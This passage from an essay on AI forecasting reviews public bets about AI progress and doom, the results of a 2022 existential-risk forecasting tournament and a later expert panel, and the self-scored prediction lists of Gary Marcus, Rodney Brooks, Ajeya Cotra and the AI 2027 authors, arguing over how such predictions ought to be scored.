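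### Moll's growth bet

Almost all these bets are about what AI can do, but the economist Benjamin Moll wanted one about its effect on the economy. Under the terms he posted, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US output per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. They have staked $60,000, and Moll and Andrew Ho have staked $240,000 against them, so both sides break even if the chance of such growth is 20%.

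Growth counts only if it takes output per person above the highest level reached up to a year earlier. If output per person falls from $90,000 to $75,000 in a recession and then recovers to $87,000, the 16% rise doesn't count because output is still below its old peak. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics someday count AI systems as people.

This bet comes close to testing the early part of Christiano's slow takeoff, because growth of 15% a year would double output in about five years. But if growth stays ordinary, the result won't show whether the skeptics or Yudkowsky were right, since he also expected ordinary growth until a sudden takeoff.

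### Betting on the end of the world

Caplan and Yudkowsky have a bet on whether AI outside human control will end the world by January 1, 2030. Yudkowsky, who took the pessimistic side, asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to save the world. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, because the pessimist could not collect after human extinction. If any biological humans are still alive on Earth's surface on the end date, Caplan wins and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation.

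In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan described the bet as mainly one on interest rates, because money that earns 5.5% a year above inflation would double by 2030 anyway. This is also why few pessimists take such bets. Someone with $100 in savings that earn 2% a year above inflation could spend it and be about $129 poorer in 2030. If they took $100 from Caplan instead, they would owe $200. Either way, they bear the loss only if the world survives, so spending the savings is the better deal however likely they think extinction is.

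Caplan found only one more taker in nine years. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he describes paying Greg Colburn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. This is like a loan to Colburn at about 20% a year. Caplan argues that people who really expected doom would be borrowing huge sums to enjoy their final years. His argument is somewhat persuasive against people who are nearly certain of doom. But someone who gives extinction a 10% chance within ten years still sees a 90% chance of needing their savings and a good credit record.

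Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, covers disasters that people would survive, so the winner could still collect. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000. Karnofsky would win the same amount from a boom as from a collapse, so his winning would not by itself show that AI was dangerous.

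Christiano and Yudkowsky also had trouble finding a bet about takeoff. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as world output doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win until just before the world ended. They settled for a bet on a mathematics contest because it had a set date.

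### Which bets get made, and which get settled

| Bet | Break-even chance that AI meets the terms | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander and Vitor, pictures | 50% | Alexander won in June 2025 |
| Barnett and Caplan, exams | 50% | Runs until January 2029 |
| Brundage and Marcus, ten tasks | 91% | Runs until the end of 2027 |
| Besiroglu and Litt, mathematics | 25% | Litt conceded in August 2026 |
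| MacAskill's side and Moll's side, growth | 20% | Runs until the end of 2033 |

People who expected faster progress won both settled bets in the table, as well as the Olympiad bet and the one that Barnett and Besiroglu lost. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a bet can end as soon as AI meets its terms but otherwise stays open until the deadline. Suppose people make 100 six-year bets, and those who expect faster progress will eventually win half of them, at a steady rate. After three years they will have won 25 and lost none. Early concessions add to the imbalance.

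Forecasts that all fall due on the same date don't have this problem, and Todd found that most of those he checked had also been too slow. So forecasts have probably been too slow more often than too fast, as the settled bets suggest, but the bets make the record look more one-sided than it is.

A bet on an AI crash has the opposite bias, because only the skeptic can win early. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* pits $5,000 from a forum user called Remmelt, who expected a crash by the end of 2026, against $25,000 from another user. A crash requires at least two of three conditions: OpenAI's annual revenue is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, and Nvidia's data center revenue is below $8.5 billion in a quarter. Remmelt is almost certain to lose, because a fall in share prices doesn't count and Claude Code's annualized revenue alone was more than six times Anthropic's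 threshold early in 2026.

People also choose which bets to accept. A reader commenting on a post by Caplan (2016) observed that someone who wins every bet has probably passed up many others he could have won. A long winning streak may show mainly that he bets only when he is nearly sure. Refused offers are rarely recorded. In June 2022, in a Fortune commentary, Marcus and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa offered Elon Musk a $500,000 bet about the future of AI, but Musk never accepted it.

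Even a settled bet may not resolve the disagreement behind it. In 2008 Caplan bet that no large member would leave the European Union by 2020, against someone who expected the union to fall apart. Britain left 30 days after the deadline. Caplan would have lost if it had left a month earlier, even though the rest of the union was still intact.

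## What a 2022 forecasting tournament found about accuracy and beliefs about risk

A forecasting tournament avoids two of the problems with bets, because everyone gets the same questions and deadlines. The results depend less on who was willing to bet, and neither side can win early. The largest tournament about threats to humanity was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had proven records on short-range questions, and 89 experts on AI or other threats, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

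### Four months of argument

Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. They could win money for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The organizers could check the short-range forecasts against events, but they couldn't wait until 2100 to pay participants. For the long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the others will say and earn more the closer they get. Suppose Farid thinks a disaster has a 10% chance but predicts that the median superforecaster will say 1%. If the median turns out to be 1%, he gets full marks whether or not the disaster happens.

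The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

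In their teams' written summaries, doubters stressed how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone. They pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down isolated tribes. Some doubters also cited track records. One team wrote that AI enthusiasts had usually been far too optimistic about the pace of progress. Another reported an argument for giving Yudkowsky's views little weight, partly because his earlier predictions had failed.

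Hardly any participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on distant questions where events would not soon prove them wrong. Some participants attributed the lack of persuasion to the format, in which they argued through written comments with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates and could wait more than a week for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

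The experts were also an unusual sample, since 42% of them had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on the answer format. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. One of the institute's employees expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to such questions, but nobody had tested this.

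### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute could score the forecasts against events. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes four large misses on AI. Three were on benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects; and QuALITY, a test of comprehension of long passages. The fourth was on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

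| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters expected much slower progress than the experts did. Even the experts gave AI winning Olympiad gold a probability close to the one Christiano gave in the bet he lost to Yudkowsky.

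If each group is scored as a single forecaster and the four results are treated as independent, the experts beat the superforecasters by six bits on the logarithmic score, or odds of about 65 to 1. But the results clearly weren't independent. The same advances in language models raised all four, so anyone who underestimated those advances was likely to be wrong on all four. If the four results amount to one observation, the experts' advantage is only about 1.5 bits, or odds of less than 3 to 1.

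The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while the median expert had predicted 600,000 and the median superforecaster 320,000. Experts expected more change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

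Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. These rules are hard to beat when many questions concern unlikely events that then don't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule, but it was not enough to beat the trend rule.

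### Accuracy and worry

The institute then divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of various risks by 2100. The medians did not rise or fall steadily from the least accurate group to the most accurate, as they should have if better forecasters were more worried or less worried. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of each long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

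These results undermine an argument that both sides make. Skeptics can't use them to dismiss fear of extinction as a belief held by bad forecasters, and people who fear extinction can't use them to claim that the best forecasters agree with them. Participants who discounted Yudkowsky because of his record relied on a rule that the participants' own results did not support.

The institute could have missed a modest link, in either direction, between forecasting skill and worry about risk, so its result does not show that forecasting skill is useless for judging risk. Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and the answers to those tended to go together, so luck had a large effect on anyone's score. If luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in accuracy, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and worry would show up as only 0.1. Among 169 people, chance alone produces a correlation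 at least that large about one time in five.

A more basic difficulty is that the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run questions, according to a passage from the tournament's report quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. When two people give the same answer, the outcome can't show which of them is the better forecaster. Karger and colleagues likewise found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

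They take this as a sign of confirmation bias. A worried participant could reply that the danger comes only with far more capable AI, so there was no reason to expect anything extreme by 2024. Both explanations fit the data, but if the second is right, short-range questions like these can hardly test the belief.

Being wrong about the speed of AI also explains only part of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered went from 0.225% for extinction caused by AI to 1% for extinction in that scenario. The AI experts went from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was therefore still six times as high when both groups assumed the same technology. The groups still disagreed about what such an AI would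 do and whether people could stop it, which no benchmark in the tournament measured.

The scores also cover only three years of forecasts that extend over 78 years. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within two years, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to questions about the end of the century.

### The expert panel since 2025

The institute has since started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts, among them computer scientists, economists and people from industry and policy research, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Most of its questions are still open, but AI has already overtaken several of the forecasts.

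In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The jump was therefore smaller than the scores suggest, but the forecast was still about five years too slow.

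Todd, a member of the panel, found the same pattern on other questions. Most panelists expected models to handle three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but models reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but it was $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

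AI seems to have advanced in mathematics faster than most forecasters expected. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous questions that each carry a $1 million award. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about a year after the panel answered. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is also on the list, followed in November. A 60% forecast for something that happened scores fairly well, but the experts had allowed 15 years for it. Todd had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a penalty of 3.8 bits. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would solve a problem of this kind around 2054.

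Forecasters have predicted some AI progress accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a different survey, about benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecasts were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Some of those who explained their answers had argued that the test looked hard instead of extending the existing trend.

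Superforecasters have moved toward the experts' view of how much AI will affect society. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated AI's effect by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The gap roughly halved in nine months. Superforecasters seem to have changed their views more in response to events than to the arguments of 2022, although this question is about AI's importance, not its danger.

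*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives forecasts from May and June 2026 of the chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. Experts who misjudge the speed of progress could therefore misjudge the risk by a factor of five.

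The groups agree much more about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would come by 2031. Both groups' forecasts therefore imply roughly a one-in-six chance by that year, so whether or not one happens by then would be little evidence of which group was right.

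### Questions due in 2030

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he says so, the experts will gain 3.2 bits on the superforecasters, and if he doesn't, they will lose only about an eighth of a bit. The question is odd because it depends on one man's judgment, but the two groups did at least give different forecasts.

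Other questions cover the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, US spending on computer research, labor force participation in rich countries, and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. Others cover global temperature, solar and wind power, public health emergencies and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check again whether accuracy is related to beliefs about risk, this time with forecasts made five to eight years ahead.

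Even when forecasting questions resolve, the answers may not change many minds about AI risk. In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their beliefs.

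Only an event that skeptics now consider very unlikely could persuade them that the risk is high. A person's current estimate has to equal the average of what she would believe after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. If her estimate is 0.12% and she gives an event a 10% chance, seeing it happen can raise her estimate to 1.2% at most. To raise it to 20%, the event would have to be one she now gives at most a 0.6% chance of happening by 2030.

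## Yearly prediction lists that skeptics score themselves

Marcus and Brooks choose their own predictions, publish them and later score themselves, whereas in a tournament the organizers choose the questions and decide who was right. Few people in AI let the public check their predictions so regularly, and both have admitted mistakes. But their good scores are due in large part to their choosing the questions and marking the answers themselves.

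### Seven predictions for 2024

On March 10, 2024, Marcus summarized his expectations for the year in a tweet with seven items. At the end of the year, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money". He said a possible partial exception was OpenAI's o3, which the company had announced in December but not yet released.

Marcus later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction, asked which version described 2024 better, and scored the original from 0 to 1.

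| Prediction | Points | Habryka's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | There were more than 20, from over ten companies |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed hard on price |
| Very little "moat" (lasting advantage) for anyone | 0.8 | Competition was strong, but the same companies stayed in front |
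| No robust solution to invented facts | 1 | Clearly true |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Few technologies have ever spread faster |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 | Nvidia made a fortune, and few companies shared the profits |

The total is 3.25 out of 7. Marcus called this very uncharitable. He said that hardly any models at GPT-4's level existed when he predicted there would be seven to ten, that nearly everyone had thought GPT-5 was imminent, and that a company trying out AI has not adopted it.

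He was right about GPT-5, which did not appear in 2024. That January, traders on one prediction market put the chance of its release before 2025 at 76%. Someone certain that it would not appear would have outscored them by about two bits, which makes this one of the best calls on any of his lists. But the prediction was "no massive advance", with GPT-5 only in parentheses. A reader who believed it would have been surprised by how well o1 and o3 did at planning and puzzles, so half a point seems fair.

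Marcus also has the better case on adoption and part of a case on profits. Only a quarter of US businesses use AI even in December 2026, so "modest" was a reasonable word for adoption in 2024. He evidently meant the profits of the companies that build models, not those of their chip supplier. These changes bring his score to about five out of seven, which Habryka thought would be a serious stretch.

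One weakness of Habryka's method is that the judge decides what counts as the opposite of a prediction. Habryka took the opposite of "modest" adoption to be either almost none or one of the fastest in history, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement in between. The method also penalizes precise claims. Marcus would have got the full point if he had written "seven or more" models.

### "High confidence" in 2025

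Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them into high, medium and low confidence, without giving probabilities. A year later, he counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions as correct.

Most of the seventeen pass Habryka's test easily, but often nobody expected the opposite. Marcus predicted that copyright lawsuits over generative AI would continue all year, and the opposite is that all of them would have ended. He predicted that "reasoning flubs" would persist, and any steady supply of mistakes made that true, even in the year when models reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad. He also predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of the work force, and probably less than 5%. One of his readers pointed out that even 5 to 10% would be massive in a single year.

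In at least nine of the seventeen predictions, Marcus explicitly forecast that something would continue. Someone who expected no change would therefore have done about as well as he did. Individual participants in the 2022 tournament didn't beat a no-change forecast either, but unlike Marcus, they hadn't chosen the questions.

Some of the listed predictions did contradict forecasts that other people had made. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus predicted that there would be no artificial general intelligence in 2025, and he was right.

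His prediction about agents is harder to score. He expected companies to hype them endlessly and agents to remain far from reliable, "except possibly in very narrow use cases". Agents had their greatest success that year in programming, which can be seen as a narrow use or as one of the largest markets for skilled work in the world. Nobody had agents that worked reliably in many kinds of jobs by the end of 2025, so his prediction fits better than its opposite. But because of the exception, almost no evidence could have refuted it.

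Marcus was also right that companies would make little or no profit from AI models. But the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about five- to sevenfold in 2025. None of his 25 predictions was about revenue, so someone relying on the list would have been unprepared for this growth.

His headline score leaves out his medium- and low-confidence predictions, which were more interesting. He predicted with medium confidence that the valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall in 2025, but they rose. He also suggested, with low confidence, that generative AI might play an important part in a large cyberattack. That November, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organizations.

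He suggested, also with low confidence, that models might not improve greatly at every task. Instead, developers might build models like o1, which are very good at tasks where people can create high-quality synthetic training data but only slightly better than GPT-4 at others. This usefully described where progress would come from and was more informative than most of the seventeen safer predictions.

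Without probabilities, we also can't tell whether his confidence was justified. He should have expected sixteen of the seventeen to come true if "high confidence" meant 95%, which would make his judgment excellent, but only thirteen or fourteen if it meant 80%, which would make him too cautious.

Outside the numbered lists, Marcus has been fairly open about his errors. He wrote that he was "flat out wrong about investors", because he had not been sure OpenAI would get another big funding round, let alone one that valued it at over $150 billion. He also conceded that AI-made misinformation had done less harm than he feared. One of his riskier predictions came true. In December 2022 he warned that deaths associated with chatbots would begin, and he counts one in 2023 as the first.

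### The list for 2026

The first of Marcus's "six or seven" predictions for 2026 was that nobody would reach artificial general intelligence in 2026 or 2027. In December 2025 he doubted that many people would publicly disagree, but the prediction has become riskier since he wrote it. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters were giving a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If 2027 ends without such an AI, someone who was nearly certain of that outcome will have outscored them by 0.6 to 1.5 bits.

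Brooks expected household robots to be "all demo and very little product", and this has held up. In the summer of 2026, he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) that no one had yet shown a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home. The "homes" in the demo videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody living in them.

Marcus also predicted that no country would take a decisive lead in generative AI. He was right, unless the American lead over China, which is still only a few months, turns out to matter far more than it has so far. He also correctly predicted that work on world models and neurosymbolic AI would escalate, but that was a safe prediction after LeCun left Meta to build world models.

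Marcus's worst prediction was about the stock market. He wrote that 2025 would be known as the year of the "peak bubble", when Wall Street began to lose confidence in generative AI. Stocks kept reaching new records until October 2026. They then fell hard, with the Nasdaq Composite losing 5.5% on November 5, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). After another drop on December 4, the index stood at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (December 2026). That was still above its highest close of 2025. If there was a bubble, it peaked at least ten months later than he said. Marcus had added that valuations "may go up before they fall", and he set no date by which people would look back and agree with him, so the prediction can stay open indefinitely.

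He did better on politics. He expected a growing backlash and thought AI would be an issue in the midterm elections for the first time. After the Democrats won in November, investors worried that the party would slow data center construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026). He also said Donald Trump might eventually distance himself from AI. Trump hasn't clearly done so, but the prediction can't be disproved because it used the words "may" and "eventually".

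Marcus's last prediction was that he would be less accurate than the year before, because the field had become more open to new ideas. Taken literally, this creates a paradox if his other six predictions all came true. Counting the seventh as correct would give him a perfect score, better than the previous year's sixteen out of seventeen, which would make it false. Counting it as false would give him six out of seven, worse than the previous year, which would make it true.

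Only the item about general intelligence concerned what language models would be able to do. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis therefore does not affect his score, although few events of 2026 were more surprising for someone who shared his view of these models.

### Brooks's dates

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published tables of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He promised to review them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. "NET 2028" means that something will happen no earlier than 2028, and "BY 2027" means that it will happen by 2027. If a prediction has both labels, the event must happen between the two dates. "NIML" means "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

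Once events have decided a date, Brooks colors it to show whether he was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. Brooks (2020) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* that a "BY 2018" turns green if the event happened in 2018. He says he has never changed the original wording or dates, but the first limited driverless taxi service is NET ("no earlier than") 2022 in the original post and NET 2021 in later tables. This one discrepancy doesn't affect his verdict, because he doesn't think such a service existed even in 2023.

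In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions held up pretty well but that he was a little too optimistic overall, although many readers had found him very pessimistic in 2018. He had hoped that by now a lab would have demonstrated a robot that carries a package from a van to inside the front door, but he knows of no such demonstration. He had also expected people to be using conversational AI with a long-term memory by 2025. Chatbots became far more fluent than he had imagined, but he thinks they still lack that kind of memory.

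Brooks's colors don't reflect this optimism very well. He predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027. The share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so he now calls the date "probably wildly optimistic", yet he also counts the prediction as correct. He expects to check off his two remaining dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, as "not wrong". Of the 53 dates in his original tables, only ten are "by" dates, which fail if something happens too late or never, and one is a bare year. The other 42 are "no earlier than" or "not in my lifetime" dates, which fail only if something happens too soon, so someone who had written "no earlier than 2100" next to everything would have scored very well.

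In 2018, though, many people with money and influence were predicting the opposite. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen have come due, and he finds that none has come true, even late. The next eight years would have surprised someone who believed the executives far more than someone who believed Brooks. His "no earlier than" dates were therefore worth publishing, though it is harder to say that of a prediction that lawsuits will continue.

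### The "next big thing"

Brooks's most impressive prediction about AI was that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He added that somebody was already working on it and had published papers. ChatGPT became famous at the very end of 2022, and language models dominated 2023. The Transformer paper had appeared in June 2017.

In January 2024, Brooks claimed victory but admitted he had been lucky about both the date and the existing paper. He now answers "No and yes" when asked whether he saw language models coming. He had no idea what the next big thing would be, and as late as January 2023 he thought it might be neurosymbolic AI.

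A skeptical judge could refuse Brooks even this much, because language models are very large examples of deep learning, not something beyond it. But Brooks has an unusually good defense. LeCun raised almost the same point in the comments on the original post, writing that the general idea of deep learning was not going away. Brooks replied that he had not meant it would. He meant that the hype would move to something new, which graduate school applicants would mention more often than deep learning. He gave this explanation five years before the event, so he did not invent it to rescue the prediction.

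His forecast seems to deserve partial credit. He knew how long ideas in AI usually take to go from a paper to a craze, and he used that knowledge well. But the forecast would have been just as correct if the craze had been about something else, so it is no evidence that he understood language models.

### Taxis with remote helpers

In January, Brooks (2025) added a category called "hemming and hawing". It covers things that seem to have happened much earlier than he predicted but that, in his view, companies have not really delivered. The main example is a driverless taxi service in a major city that picks people up and drops them off where they like, which he had predicted for no earlier than 2032. By the end of 2024, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that he admitted "looks and feels like this".

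Brooks objects that people still help the cars. When a car can't work out how to proceed, remote workers can tell it to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treated more than 7,000 dark signals as stop signs, but they sometimes sent a request for a human to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the replies came late and stationary cars blocked intersections. The outage is good evidence that the human helpers matter, and Brooks is right that they make the service more expensive to run.

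Still, a passenger rides in a car with nobody at the wheel, and most people who read his prediction in 2018 would say he had ruled this out until 2032. An outside judge would probably mark him as too pessimistic. The new category lets him avoid that verdict, but he does tell readers about the problem, which is more honest than silently counting the prediction as a success.

He has also applied his definition inconsistently. He separately predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In 2026 he relaxed the definition for this prediction to count services with remote helpers, because Waymo would have to go from about ten cities to fifty in a single year to prove him wrong. If he applied the relaxed definition to San Francisco too, the prediction for 2032 would be a clear miss.

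Brooks writes about what his list left out, a habit others could copy. He says he failed to foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9, which went from 46 flights to 582 in eight years. He also says that in 2018 he nearly predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but dropped the idea because he knew nothing about the subject.

His newest predictions, which run to 2036, will be harder to score. For example, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands. He says it may improve markedly and still be pathetic, but he hasn't explained how to judge whether it is.

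### People on the other side who grade themselves

People who take AI risk seriously also score their own predictions, and some report lower scores than the skeptics do. Ajeya Cotra entered her forecasts for 2025 in a public survey in December 2024. The organizers wrote the questions and later determined the answers. Her forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where OpenAI announced a jump from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered.

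Her biggest error, though, was underestimating AI revenue. She expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $17 billion in December 2025, and it reached about $30.5 billion. Part of the error may have come from the survey, which gave the previous year's figure as $4.5 billion, while a friend of hers thought it was $6.4 billion. If she had applied the same growth rate to the higher figure, she would have predicted about $24 billion, which is still too low but much closer.

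For 2026 she gave medians and ranges. She expected the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169, close to what the existing trend implied, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. Her median for revenue was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of exceeding $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, so this forecast will probably be too low as well.

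Cotra also listed five things that AI probably still would not be able to do by the end of 2026, and said she expected to be wrong about one of them. One was writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Given this fall's proofs, that prediction is very likely wrong. At her stated 80% confidence, the penalty is 2.3 bits for a wrong prediction and 0.3 bits for a correct one.

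She gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform the world's leading expert in every field by the end of the year. If it doesn't, someone who called this impossible will score only 0.07 bits better than she does. But when Marcus tallies his correct predictions, "no AGI this year" counts as much as his far harder prediction about GPT-5.

"AI 2027" is a story about how AI might develop, with many numerical predictions in it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the story, compared those numbers with what had happened by early 2026. They found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the story's pace, so what took a year in the story would take about eighteen months in reality. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, and the median was 84%. They used 65%, the lowest of the three figures, as their headline result.

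The AI Futures Project gave itself 17% on how much AI was speeding up AI research, but said in a comment on its post that this grade was arguably too harsh. A METR study published after the scenario had led the project to lower its estimate of the speedup in early 2025, so the speedup in late 2025 was only about what it had originally estimated for early 2025. The original estimate was still wrong, and the project counted that against itself. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, the project said that revenue was ahead of the scenario.

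FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has since reviewed the scenario's predictions more favorably. Its staff had studied the scenario's models before publication and expected slower progress, and the company found the scenario farfetched at the time. A year later, it described many of the specific predictions as "scarily close" to reality.

### How to make a list harder to pass

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the industry, ends each edition with about ten predictions. Of the 69 it has graded since 2018, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. Marcus's sixteen out of seventeen is 94%, but the comparison doesn't show that he is the better forecaster.

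Suppose Gita predicts ten things that everyone agrees are 95% likely. She can expect to get nine or ten right without knowing anything special. Hal picks ten questions on which informed people are evenly split, says he is 70% sure of each answer, and gets seven right. Hal gets fewer right than Gita, whose predictions told readers nothing new, but he beats the common opinion by a total of about 1.2 bits on a logarithmic score.

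A fair list would therefore meet the two conditions Hanson set in 2008 by giving probabilities and including a rival forecast, and the rivals would disagree on most of its items. It would also define success. As an example, one of Habryka's readers reworded the GPT-5 prediction to say that nobody would release a system in 2024 that, through more initial training, improved on GPT-4's general abilities as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3's. Marcus would have been right under that wording, and there would have been little argument about reasoning models. But the reader added that few people he knew would have disagreed with the reworded prediction.

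Someone other than the forecaster should score the predictions, and preferably not an opponent, since Habryka's score of 3.25 may be as slanted as Marcus's 7. If there is no neutral judge, it helps to commit in advance to what evidence would change a verdict. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026), an outsider's assessment of Aschenbrenner's essay, gives a verdict on each of eight major predictions and states what later evidence would reverse it.

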